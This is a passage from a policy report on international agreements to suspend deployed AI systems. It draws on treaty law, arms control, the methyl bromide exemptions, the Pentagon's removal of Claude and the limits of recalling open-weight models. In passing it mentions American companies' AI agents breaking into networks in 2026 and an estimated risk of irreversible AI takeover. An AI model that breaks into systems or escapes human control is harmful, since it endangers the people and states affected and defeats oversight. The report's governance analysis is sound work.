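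Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division under President Biden, argues that AI companies don't need to coordinate to deliver safe products, and that the law already permits legitimate collaboration on safety. He is right when a danger is confined to one company's system. But when rivals' systems pose the same danger, joint testing and shared warnings don't give any company a reason to stop first.

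Uncertainty about antitrust law already discourages cooperation that may be legal. Just Security reports that the law is too unclear for companies' lawyers to let researchers contact their counterparts at other laboratories about security problems. This is a good reason to issue guidance on sharing warnings, but not to grant a general exemption, which would also cover deals to protect profits. Felstead wants clearer protection for safety work but also opposes a general exemption, because a few companies already dominate much of the AI industry.

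## Mutual suspension in agreements between states

Companies that switch off their systems on a government's orders have no antitrust problem. If two governments each promised to give such an order, they could also bind laboratories that would never sign a pledge with each other. States have long made promises, mostly in arms control, that hold only while the other side keeps its own.

### How treaties make duties reciprocal

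A treaty binds nobody until it enters into force. A treaty between two states usually does so when they exchange documents of ratification, so neither is bound before the other. Larger treaties require a certain number of ratifications, or those of named states. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has not entered into force because some of the states it names have not ratified it.

Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a 1969 agreement on how treaties work, if one of two parties to a treaty commits a material breach, the other may end the treaty or suspend all or part of it. A material breach means repudiating the treaty or violating a provision essential to its purpose. A state that suspends a treaty stops keeping its promise for a time, so if it had promised to keep its AI systems off, it would switch them back on. China and Russia have joined the Convention.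 The United States has not, but it accepts many of its rules as customary law.

If one state breaches a treaty among three or more, the others can agree unanimously to suspend or end it. A state that the breach especially affects can suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. This works for trade, because a state can raise tariffs on one country alone, but a state can't restart a public AI service against only one country. Any innocent party can also suspend its own duties if the breach "radically changes the position of every party". Its drafters had disarmament in mind, and this rule would suit an AI suspension too.

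A state that invokes a breach must notify the others and wait at least three months, except in cases of special urgency. That wait, like the 30 days of the Iran snapback, is far too long for a running AI system, but the Convention lets parties set a shorter deadline.

Arms control treaties commonly let a state withdraw on notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. The state remains bound by the treaty during the notice period, which gives the other side time to respond. In December 2001, the United States gave Russia six months' notice that it was leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences.

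### What happened to New START

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each country could inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year. They exchanged data every six months and notified each other when missiles moved.

Inspections under the New START treaty stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to resume them. The United States formally accused Russia of non-compliance in January 2023. On February 21, President Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation, citing Western support for Ukraine. Russia said it would stay within the treaty's limits. The treaty had a clause for withdrawal but none for suspension, and the United States called the move legally invalid.

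The United States responded in March by ceasing to send Russia the half-yearly data. In June it stopped reporting the status and location of its missiles and launchers, withheld data from test flights and revoked Russian inspectors' visas. It called these steps countermeasures. The law of countermeasures, which is separate from Article 60, lets an injured state withhold its own performance, in proportion, until the offender complies. The United States also said it would keep to the warhead limits. The treaty expired in February 2026.

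Each government had stopped letting the other monitor it but still promised to observe the limits. That was tolerable because satellites can still count missile silos and submarines, and loading extra warheads takes time. A suspended AI model can be running again within minutes, and satellites cannot show whether a government's researchers are using it. If inspections ended, neither side would have much reason to believe the other's systems were still off. A treaty on suspending AI should therefore treat a refusal to admit inspectors as a material breach in itself.

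A state can also respond to an alleged violation by suspending an entire treaty. In February 2019 the United States suspended the treaty banning intermediate-range ground-launched missiles, accusing Russia of violating it. Russia announced its own suspension the next day, and the treaty ended six months later.

### What the AI drafts would stop

Researchers have drafted several agreements on AI, including one by Scher and colleagues of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2025. That year Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten also proposed a "conditional AI safety treaty". The AI Futures Project has plans for pacing, first in the United States and then internationally. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause", which would stop new training through the design of chips. In the table, inference means running a trained model to answer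 requests.

| Draft | What stops | What starts it | Models already in use | Response to a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Large training runs and research leading to superintelligence | The agreement itself | Keep running on monitored chips | Sanctions, visa bans, disruption of the project |
| Scholefield, Martin and Barten | Development of a model above a computing threshold | Safety institutes judge the risk unacceptable | Outside the pause on development | Trade limits on uncertified states, in one scheme they discuss |
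| AI Futures Project, domestic | Some or all frontier development | A government order | Keep running and earning | Penalties for companies; faster development if China gets too close |
| AI Futures Project, international | The same, in both countries | A US–China agreement | Keep running if inspectors can check the chips | Destruction of computing capacity if the deal collapses |
| Hardwired pause | Production of chips that can train models, then frontier training | The United States and China agree, and each can verify the other | Approved models keep running | Loss of chip supplies; the other side may resume |

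Scholefield, Martin and Barten's draft treaty makes a pause conditional on danger rather than on a rival's behaviour. An international network of AI safety institutes would audit models trained above the threshold and could order a pause. States would make this if-then commitment together, and ratification would be the condition for joining. It is the only one of these drafts in which a finding about a particular model starts the halt. A similar clause for deployed systems would have to let the institutes act against a model after its release.

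Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that would ban training runs using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for runs above 10²². Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about four times the upper limit. Nobody could train it again under the agreement, but its users could keep running it. The limit is a rough guide to what future models could do, so it can't identify an existing model that has turned out to be dangerous.

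The proposal's system for checking compliance would be more useful for a suspension. The proposal would prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s (a type of Nvidia chip), or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and are roughly enough to run one copy of DeepSeek-R1. Inspectors inside the facilities would determine whether chips were training models or only running them. If inspectors can do that, they can probably also tell whether a model is running when it should be off. They would miss small groups of chips outside the facilities, but nobody could serve millions of customers with so few chips.

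*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists restricting inference as a capacity that governments may need, for example to prevent misuse or uncontrolled automated AI research. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists claims that one party might want to verify about another, including what a running model is used for and the size and speed of the computing behind it.

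The AI Futures Project's domestic plan begins with a temporary pause on improving models, possibly by requiring companies to spend all their computing power on outside customers. Later options would let companies use a share of that power for development, bar them from using models less than about nine months old for AI research, or cap the risk each company may run, at 1% a month in the example. The plan notes that a risk cap would give companies a reason to "un-deploy" a model they caught misbehaving. This would suspend a running system, but it would not depend on rivals doing the same.

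A mutual suspension between states might have to go further than a domestic one. If the United States and China agreed to pause before they had built a way to inspect each other's chips, each might have to shut down most of its chips temporarily, because neither government could tell whether the other's chips were serving customers or training a new model. Most AI services would then go offline, even though nobody had found them dangerous. Poor verification could force both states into the broad suspension that the drafts discussed in this report try to avoid.

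Scher and colleagues also depart from Article 60 in their response to a breach. Article 60 lets the injured state stop keeping its own promise. If running a dangerous system threatens everyone, though, a second state that restarts its own system recovers its income but adds to the danger. Sanctions put pressure on the offender without adding to the danger. The further measures in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the same group's work, include destroying a violator's infrastructure. A state with nuclear weapons might well treat such an attack as an act of war, so the threat would be credible mainly against weaker countries.

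### Why the hardwired pause keeps models running

The hardwired pause would halt production of chips that can train new frontier models for about ten years and replace them with chips designed only for inference. According to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, an interview with two of the researchers, the new chips could be set up to run only approved models.

The plan relies on a few suppliers, because the governments that control them could cut off a state that broke the agreement. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and it depends on mirrors from one German company, Zeiss. Training would also be hard to hide, since GPT-6 Astra took more than 100,000 chips and probably four to six months to train. William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, told Nautilus that China as a whole has less AI hardware than OpenAI.

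Running a model is much easier to hide than training one. A government could keep using a suspended system for cyberattacks or research with only a small fraction of the chips that trained it. The strongest argument for the hardwired pause, that cheating is only worthwhile on an enormous scale, therefore doesn't apply to a ban on running systems.

Barry Eichengreen, Fithian and Wesley Holliday, writing in Mint, argue that leaving existing models on would let states keep benefiting from AI without the disruption that further training might bring. A pause in training would also make inference cheaper to supply, because a company could build a chip around one model without worrying that a better one would soon replace it. Leaving models on has a political advantage too. 80,000 Hours observes that many people who hear "slow down AI" imagine someone pulling the plug on ChatGPT, and are reassured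 to learn that they could keep using it as before.

The proposal thus treats switching off as very disruptive. It would have states give up ten years of new frontier models but keep the ones they have. This makes sense politically, because few identifiable people are harmed when progress doesn't happen.

The concession would become harder to reverse over time. After five years of a hardwired pause, hospitals and factories might depend on a small number of approved models. If one of those models proved dangerous, chips with its parameters built into them would be useless for anything else. By contrast, if chips ran only approved models, the two governments could agree to withdraw approval and the hardware would enforce the suspension. The treaty would need to specify who could withdraw approval and on what evidence.

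Eichengreen and his co-authors argue that states could sustain a pause because they are in a repeated game, in which a government that cheats today loses the benefits of cooperation later. Suppose a state gains G by cheating and then loses V in every following year because the agreement has collapsed. If it values each year at a fraction δ of the year before, cheating doesn't pay as long as

G < δV / (1 − δ).

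With V = 5 and δ = 0.9, the state keeps the agreement if the gain from breaking it is below 45. With δ = 0.6, it breaks the agreement for any gain above 7.5. The three authors warn that policymakers in both countries may lack the patience to keep cooperating. A politician facing an election may well be closer to the second case.

### Who gains from a mutual halt

The usual objection to any such deal is that the weaker side would use it to catch up. Scher and colleagues partly accept this, listing the loss of America's technological lead among their plan's disadvantages. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. In an illustration, the AI Futures Project puts the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75% if development runs at full speed, and at about 40% if the United States slows down as much as it can while staying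 ahead of China. These figures are assumptions made for a proposal, not measurements, but they explain why the group wants an international deal.

A mutual halt avoids the problem only if it covers the right activities. If both states switched off public access and nothing else, the American lead would probably grow, because closing access also limits distillation. If both instead stopped using their models internally, the gap would probably narrow, because American laboratories use stronger models to write most of their code and would lose more research speed. Halting both activities would have both effects, and nobody has published a good estimate of the net result. In any of these cases, laboratories that kept training models would still advance, but more slowly.

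Like a leading company, the leading state also has more income to lose. Some analysts want it to increase its lead before negotiating. Fist, Khan and colleagues argue in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that a longer American lead would give the United States more time to manage risks and more leverage. They also want the government to develop verification technology so that states that distrust each other can make agreements. The two aims can conflict, because a government that has worked to extend its lead will find that lead harder to give up, and its rival may suspect that the talks are meant to preserve it.

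Supporters of a deal reply that each side fears the other's systems, so each would give something up to have them suspended. That explains the weaker side's interest in a deal better than the leader's. The next example, with invented numbers, shows why.

| | Leading state | Trailing state |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from switching off its own systems | 30 | 8 |
| Harm averted by its own halt | 25 | 5 |
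| Harm averted by the other's halt | 12 | 20 |
| Result of halting alone | −5 | −3 |
| Result of a mutual halt | +7 | +17 |

Neither state would stop alone, but both gain if they stop together. If the leader puts the danger from its own systems at only 10, its result from a mutual halt falls to −8 and it refuses, however much the other side wants the deal. Because the rival's systems are weaker, fear of them is rarely enough to make the leader agree, and it usually has to fear its own systems too. The break-ins by American companies' AI agents in 2026 therefore bear more directly on the American decision than any estimate of Chinese capabilities.

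AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes enforcing a deal by giving inspectors from both countries physical access to frontier companies and read-only access to their messages, code and computing records. The inspectors could probably detect internal use of a suspended model. They would also see a lot of information that a company would not want a rival state to have, including weaknesses that the state's spies could exploit.

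Neither the US nor the Chinese government sounds close to accepting mutual suspension. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Chinese state media and commentators claimed that Washington had asked for talks because it feared losing its lead (Asia Times, 2026). Each side can therefore see the other's interest in restraint as a sign of weakness, which discourages both from proposing a halt first.

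### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

After President Xi visited the White House in September 2026, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. The White House calls the subject "super intelligence", while China's foreign ministry calls the forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. The next meeting was due by November.

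On November 10, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to use their AI dialogue to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, discuss keeping humans in command of the technology, and set up a direct channel for incident alerts, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later the governments had not announced a date for the dialogue, who would staff the channel, or what either side should do after an alert. China's public summary didn't mention pre-release testing or human control, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out.

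Trump and Xi then met for about an hour in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government put this in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's state news agency gave a more general account, quoting Xi as saying that the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The understanding would restrict what a system may decide, but both armies could keep their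 systems running.

The dialogue's public agenda includes neither suspending deployed systems nor a joint pause in training. In Shenzhen, Trump repeated his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. The two countries also remain in dispute over chips. Washington restricts what Chinese companies can buy or rent abroad, which makes the shared control of chip production in the hardwired pause a distant prospect. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

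A suspension agreement could use the dialogue's incident channel. If an American AI agent broke into Chinese networks, Washington could report the breach, say that the company responsible had switched the agent off, and ask Beijing to check its own similar systems. Christopher LaRoche, cited in EconoTimes, warns that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical fault for an attack. Prompt notice would reduce that risk. To turn the channel into a mutual commitment, the governments would have to agree on which incidents require a halt, how quickly each must carry it out, and how the other can check.

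## Exemptions for national security and critical uses

A government that agreed to suspend AI systems alongside a rival would almost certainly ask to keep some of them running, and companies would ask the same for some of their customers. The most likely exemptions are for hospitals, power grids, cyber defence and the armed forces.

Some requests for exemption are reasonable. Suppose a hospital relies on an AI agent to decide which emergency scans a doctor sees first, and no longer employs the people who used to do it. Switching the agent off could kill patients within days, while leaving it on adds almost nothing to the danger that prompted the halt. A company's lost income, L, doesn't include the harm to those patients. Drafts like Scher and colleagues' avoid the problem by stopping training and leaving existing models on, but a suspension of deployed systems has to deal with it.

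Cyber defence is a harder case because defenders and attackers both need to find software flaws, whether to patch them or exploit them. In May 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, called Anthropic's Mythos model "a separate national security moment" because of its skill at finding and patching vulnerabilities, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In June, selected American companies and agencies were the first to get Mythos back. If that happened during a joint halt with China, Beijing would see them as keeping their best tool for breaking into Chinese networks. The list of exempt users could also grow to include allies. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI has cyber defence partnerships with Japan, South Korea, Germany and the European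 Union's cybersecurity agency.

### How 20 exempt units become 40

Suppose Alder and Birch each serve 100 units of use, 20 of them critical, and agree to suspend the rest. Alder then relabels 20 of its other 80 units as critical, classifying a bank's chat assistant as fraud prevention and a retailer's ordering agent as food supply. Alder therefore keeps 40 units running and suspends 60 instead of 80.

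Birch can read the categories on Alder's exemption list but can't see which customers Alder has put in them. If Birch applies its own list honestly, the customers it turns away can move to Alder by describing themselves as critical. A company that expects this will ask for a longer list from the start. If Birch gets an exemption for 40 of its 100 units and relabels a quarter of the other 60 as critical, it keeps 55 running. If Alder then insists on exempting 55 and relabels a quarter of the remaining 45, it keeps about 66 running, so each round shrinks the halt by a quarter.

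Counting units also understates how much an exemption weakens a suspension if the exempt work is the most dangerous. Suppose Alder's 20 exempt units do military and cyber work that accounts for half the danger from its system. The other 80 units share the other half, so halting 60 of them removes only 37.5% of the danger.

### Methyl bromide and the strawberry growers

The best-documented attempt to limit exemptions concerns methyl bromide, an ozone-destroying gas that farmers inject into soil to kill pests before planting. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, industrial countries agreed to stop producing and importing it from January 1, 2005, except for uses that had no substitute.

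Under the Montreal Protocol, a grower who wanted an exemption to use methyl bromide applied to his own government. If the government agreed, it nominated the use, with a tonnage, to the other parties. A use qualified as critical only if losing the gas would significantly disrupt a market and no feasible alternative existed. A committee of specialists under the treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel examined each nomination and recommended an amount (*Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues*, 2024). The parties then decided together.

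The early exemptions for methyl bromide were large. Down To Earth (2004) reported that the parties had allowed industrial countries more than 12,500 tonnes for 2005 and then added more than 2,600. For 2006 they agreed on more than 11,700 tonnes, plus 3,000 provisionally. The American list of exempted uses also grew after the ban began. In December 2005 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA 2005) added newly approved uses and released another 610,665 kilograms from stocks, about 2.4% of the American baseline of 25,528 tonnes, which *Other Regulatory Information*, an archived government page, dates to 1991. By then the campaign group PANNA had already complained, in *Methyl Bromide Loophole for U.S. Prolongs Ozone Hole*, that the promised end of the gas "has not happened".

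Critical-use exemptions for methyl bromide under the Montreal Protocol had nearly ended by 2024. The parties' decision for that year, published by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, lists a single critical use, 3.857 tonnes for strawberry runners in Canada, minus Canada's existing stocks. The 3.857 tonnes is about one four-thousandth of the amount for 2005.

Several rules pushed the total down. The parties agreed on tonnages for only a year or two at a time, so growers who wanted to continue had to justify their exemptions again. Governments had to count existing stocks first, and industrial countries had to show that they were researching substitutes. Growers did find substitutes, and it is hard to say how much of the fall the rules caused, but the rules at least kept growers from treating exemptions as permanent.

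According to the United Nations Environment Programme's page *Methyl bromide*, the Montreal Protocol exempts the fumigation of goods in quarantine or before shipment from the phase-out and requires only that countries report it. This fumigation has continued to use thousands of tonnes of methyl bromide a year, long after critical uses, which faced a limit and a review, dwindled to almost nothing.

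An AI suspension could copy only part of the Montreal Protocol's procedure for exempting critical uses of methyl bromide. A committee that takes months to review a nomination is too slow for a 90-day halt, so the parties would have to agree on the list of exempt uses before the suspension began. The Protocol's emergency rule, which allows up to 20 tonnes, is a better model for needs that nobody foresaw. Under a similar rule, a hospital in an epidemic could get a small, fixed amount of AI use immediately and justify it afterwards. The Protocol also had the advantage that growers needed less methyl bromide each year, whereas organisations that use AI are coming to need it more.

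### Exceptions that states judge for themselves

Security exceptions usually set no limit on quantity and have no committee to approve their use. Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the basic treaty of world trade, lets a state take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including war "or other emergency in international relations". For decades governments disagreed about whether anyone else could review such a claim.

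In 2019, a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel ruled for the first time on the security exception in Article XXI. Ukraine had complained that Russia was blocking Ukrainian goods from crossing Russian territory to reach Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia invoked the exception and said the panel had no power to review that decision, and the United States took a similar view of the article. The panel disagreed and held that it could decide for itself whether an emergency existed. A state could choose its own essential security interests, but only in good faith, and its measures had to have some plausible connection with them. Russia still won, because the panel found that relations between the two countries had been in a state of emergency since 2014.

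The ruling suggests that outsiders can check part of a security claim if the text ties it to something they can observe, such as a war. But such rulings can be hard to enforce. In 2022 other panels rejected the American claim that tariffs on steel and aluminium fell under Article XXI. The United States refused to accept the rulings and appealed to the WTO's appeals body, which had no members left to hear the case.

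Recent AI laws give outsiders even less to check. The European Union's AI Act excludes systems only where their use is exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which is slightly narrower than the complete exclusion of defence described in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026). The Act therefore still covers a hospital's use of a model that an army also uses. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, excludes national defence entirely. It also does not require states to apply it to activities that protect their national security, on the understanding that they respect international law and their own democratic institutions.

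| Exception | Who decides that it applies | Limit on amount | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methyl bromide, critical uses | The parties, advised by specialists | Tonnes for each use | After a year or two |
| Methyl bromide, quarantine | The state using it | None | Never |
| GATT Article XXI | The state, though a panel can check for an emergency | None | With the emergency, in theory |
| EU AI Act, defence and security | The user's purpose, in practice as the state describes it | None | Never |
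| Council of Europe convention, national security | The state | None | Never |

A suspension pledge that copied the wording of the AI laws would let each government keep any system running for any purpose it called security. The other government could hardly object, since it would have signed the same wording for the same reason.

### What the Pentagon would not go without

The American military's dispute with Anthropic suggests how a government would use that freedom. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 Anthropic won an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years to bring AI into the Pentagon's work, and in August it announced a deal to supply all three branches of government.

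That autumn the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to bar the company from defence work. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to make Anthropic provide its services without the restrictions. Three days later President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products.

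The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk and said it wouldn't let a vendor restrict "the lawful use of a critical capability", according to KIOS's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Anthropic had tried to rule out only two uses of its system. A company that announced a complete shutdown under a pledge with its rivals could expect a harsher response, and Hegseth's threat shows that a government may have legal means to keep the system running.

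Removing Claude took much longer than removing Fable. A Pentagon memo of March 6 gave commanders 180 days to remove it, including from systems involved in nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. In CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, says she alone may grant exemptions, for "mission-critical activities" with "no viable alternative" and a plan to limit the risk. This resembles the methyl bromide test, except that one of the department's own officials decides instead of the committee. An unreliable model could do the most damage in the activities most likely to pass this test.

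Accounts of the removal conflict. On September 10, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models, and that everything on Maven, the military's main intelligence platform, had moved months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On October 5, the Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. But people familiar with the matter said Claude had still been in use the week before, including in operations against Iran, and several described it as part of Maven (*Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, reprinted by MyJoyOnline). Michael had reason to make the change sound easy, and some of the BBC's sources were contractors who had worked on these systems. Even on the official account, the department took more than seven months to stop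 using a product it had called an unacceptable risk, while the same government reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take Fable offline.

The comparison is a little unfair, because the Pentagon was at war and had to install replacements on classified networks. "This is not just Outlook where you could delete it from your desktop," Michael said, as quoted in The Hans India's *Pentagon Flags Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk*. But the episode is informative because the military gave up Claude only as it brought in models from OpenAI, xAI and others. Michael told Vincent that relying on a single model had been a mistake. With several suppliers, the Pentagon can easily withstand one company's suspension, but a joint suspension would remove the substitutes as well. If the Pentagon refused to suspend, American courts would be reluctant to interfere. In April an appeals court declined to block the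 supply chain label, citing the need to secure "vital AI technology during an active military conflict", as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records.

Some government uses of AI are not vital, however. One official told Vincent that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for ordinary office work, doesn't let staff build agents or connect a model to their email. The official could do in 20 minutes at home, with a private Claude subscription, what took four hours on government systems. A state could switch off a platform like that for 90 days without much harm. The case for an exemption is strongest for intelligence analysis and cyber defence. An exemption for all "government use" would also protect a lot of office work.

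A company may be unable to suspend the copies of its model that a government runs. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic has no access to Claude once the government has deployed it in a national security system. It can't see how the Pentagon uses the model, and its limits on that use are only contractual. A commitment to switch those copies off would therefore have to come from the government, though Anthropic could promise to withhold updates.

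### Keeping the list short

A closed list limits relabelling by naming users instead of categories. Alder can count a chain of gyms as "health care", but it can't add the chain to a list of 300 named hospitals. Naming users also means the developer doesn't have to work out who qualifies, which Anthropic couldn't do with Fable.

The parties should also require evidence that no fallback would be adequate. Many hospitals and banks could probably switch to an older model, as Cosmic did when Fable went offline, and would need no exemption if the suspension didn't cover that model. Cyber defenders would more often need the strongest system, because an older one may miss flaws that attackers can find.

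A quota limits the total number of exempt units. If Alder may keep only 20 units running, every retailer it relabels as critical takes capacity from a hospital, and the hospital will object. In the example, the quota brings the 40 units back down to 20. The parties could also use expiry dates to shrink the quota, allowing 20 units in the first month, 15 in the second and 10 in the third. This would give exempt users time to prepare a fallback and a reason to do it.

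Outside review would catch false labels that a quota misses, such as a cyberattack team listed as defenders. The neutral party that judges whether the trigger has been met could also judge exemptions, if it could inspect the users.

Equal quotas remove the incentive to answer a long list of exemptions with a longer one, because a state that expects its rival to cheat on the wording gains nothing by lengthening its own list. But the parties have to decide what should be equal. Suppose the leading state runs its systems on 100,000 chips and the trailing state on 20,000. If each may keep 10%, the leading state has 10,000 chips running and the trailing state 2,000. If each may keep 5,000 chips, the leading state gives up 95% of its capacity and the trailing state 75%. The leading state will prefer equal shares and the trailing state equal numbers, and neither measure is obviously fairer.

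### Secret systems

Governments would resist naming secret users, since a list of the agencies and bases that depend on a model would show a rival what to target. They might accept broad categories such as "intelligence analysis", but a state could easily stretch these to cover other uses. They would be even less likely to allow outside review of secret work, because inspectors would have to see some of the intelligence to confirm that a system was really analysing it. A state could offer review by its own judges or legislators, but that would reassure its citizens more than its rival.

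A quota on exempt systems is more acceptable if it counts computing power instead of tasks. Each government could put its exempt systems in a few declared buildings and let foreign inspectors count the chips going in, without learning what the chips do. New START similarly limited deployed warheads and left each side to choose their targets. Equal quotas and expiry dates are compatible with secrecy too. The treaty should make reductions take effect automatically on a fixed date, so that a government has to explain itself only if it requests more time.

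A chip quota limits the scale of a secret system's work but not its uses, and a few copies of a strong model may be enough for one damaging attack. The parties could therefore ban some uses even for exempt systems. Broadband Breakfast reports that OpenAI says its contracts with the Pentagon rule out using its technology to direct autonomous weapons or for mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon refused two similar restrictions from Anthropic, so it may object less to such limits than to a supplier that seems to claim a veto. A rival state still could not confirm that the Pentagon was following the limits.

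The Pentagon's version of Claude scores the risk of each prompt and stores the scores where Anthropic can't read them. An inspector with clearance from the host government could check those scores and tell the other side only whether the number of high-risk prompts had passed an agreed limit. The other side would have to trust the inspector and the software that produced the scores. Caroline Zier, who leads national security strategy at OpenAI and used to work at the Pentagon, has urged American negotiators to watch what they get back for any information they share with China. A weekly yes or no from each government would reveal very little, and both would receive the same amount of information.

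## Open-weight models and copies already distributed

Anthropic can't switch off the copies of Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks, but it knows who holds them and has a contract with that customer. The developer of an open-weight model usually doesn't know who is running it.

### Why nobody can recall a download

A hosted model's parameters stay on servers that the developer controls, and every customer request goes through those servers. The developer can therefore close a single account, as Anthropic did after finding that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026). The developer can also refuse all requests at once, as Anthropic did with Fable and Mythos.

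Users receive an open-weight model as a set of files and run it with software that never contacts the developer, so the developer has no account to close and no way to push an update. If the developer publishes a corrected version, the old one keeps working for anyone who doesn't switch. Every copy works as well as the original and can be copied again, so taking down the official download page only makes the model harder to get for people who don't already have it.

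Licences don't help much in withdrawing copies already distributed. Meta's Llama licence requires users who break its terms to delete the models, but Meta can't enforce that against people it can't identify. DeepSeek has no such right over R1, because it published the model under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and resell it and has no clause for withdrawing permission.

Developers can't change or withdraw open models that people have come to depend on. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts this as a benefit, but it also prevents developers from suspending the models. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), a developer that releases its weights permanently loses the ability to monitor use, improve safeguards or withdraw the model. Governments lose this ability too. Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce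 the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that once the weights are out, export controls work only at other points in the supply chain.

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed in June 2026 that the release of an unsafe frontier model be "blocked or reversed". A regulator can reverse the release of a hosted model, but it can only block the release of an open-weight one, so it has to finish all its testing of an open-weight model before release.

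### Licensed copies and stolen ones

Some developers, including Cohere and Mistral, also sell models that run on the customer's own machines. The developer knows each of these customers, so it can write a duty to switch the model off into the contract and sue a customer that ignores it. It can also add a technical control, such as encrypting the parameters so that the model stops unless the developer renews the key every 30 days. Many customers would refuse to give a supplier that power, almost certainly including the Pentagon.

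A pledge should specify whether it covers licensed copies. If it doesn't, a company could sell licences to its largest customers just before the halt so that they keep access throughout. To prevent this, each signatory could declare how many licensed copies exist and collect signed statements from customers that they have switched off their copies.

Licensed copies can also leak. In January 2024 an unfamiliar model appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. A year earlier, Meta had offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone posted the parameters for anyone to download. Reputable companies may refuse to host a leaked model, but otherwise its developer has no more control over it than over an open release.

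A government that stole a model would probably keep the theft secret, so the developer might never learn that a copy was running. AI Futures Project believes American companies are far from secure against theft by states. A stolen copy would also become more valuable during a suspension, because the thief would have a system that its competitors had switched off.

Suspension makes it harder to steal a model's parameters. A developer that isn't serving customers doesn't need the parameters on thousands of servers. It can delete most copies and keep one or two encrypted on disconnected machines. A pledge could require this, which would also make secret internal use harder.

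### How much use would move

Let U be the amount of use that the signatories suspend, and m the share of it that moves to models outside the pledge. The net fall in use is

U × (1 − m).

If the signatories suspend 100 units of use and 20% of that use moves to open-weight models, total use falls by 80 units. If 60% moves, it falls by only 40, but the signatories lose the same income during the halt.

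Danger may fall by more or less than use does. Let r be the danger of a unit of use after it moves, divided by its danger before. The danger falls by U × (1 − r × m). Moving to a weaker model lowers r because that model can do less harm, but moving to one without safeguards or monitoring may raise it.

| Share that moves | Fall in use | Fall in danger if r = 0.5 | Fall in danger if r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
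| 20% | 80 | 90 | 60 |
| 60% | 40 | 70 | −20 |

In the last case the suspension does more harm than good. With 60% moving, this happens whenever r exceeds about 1.67.

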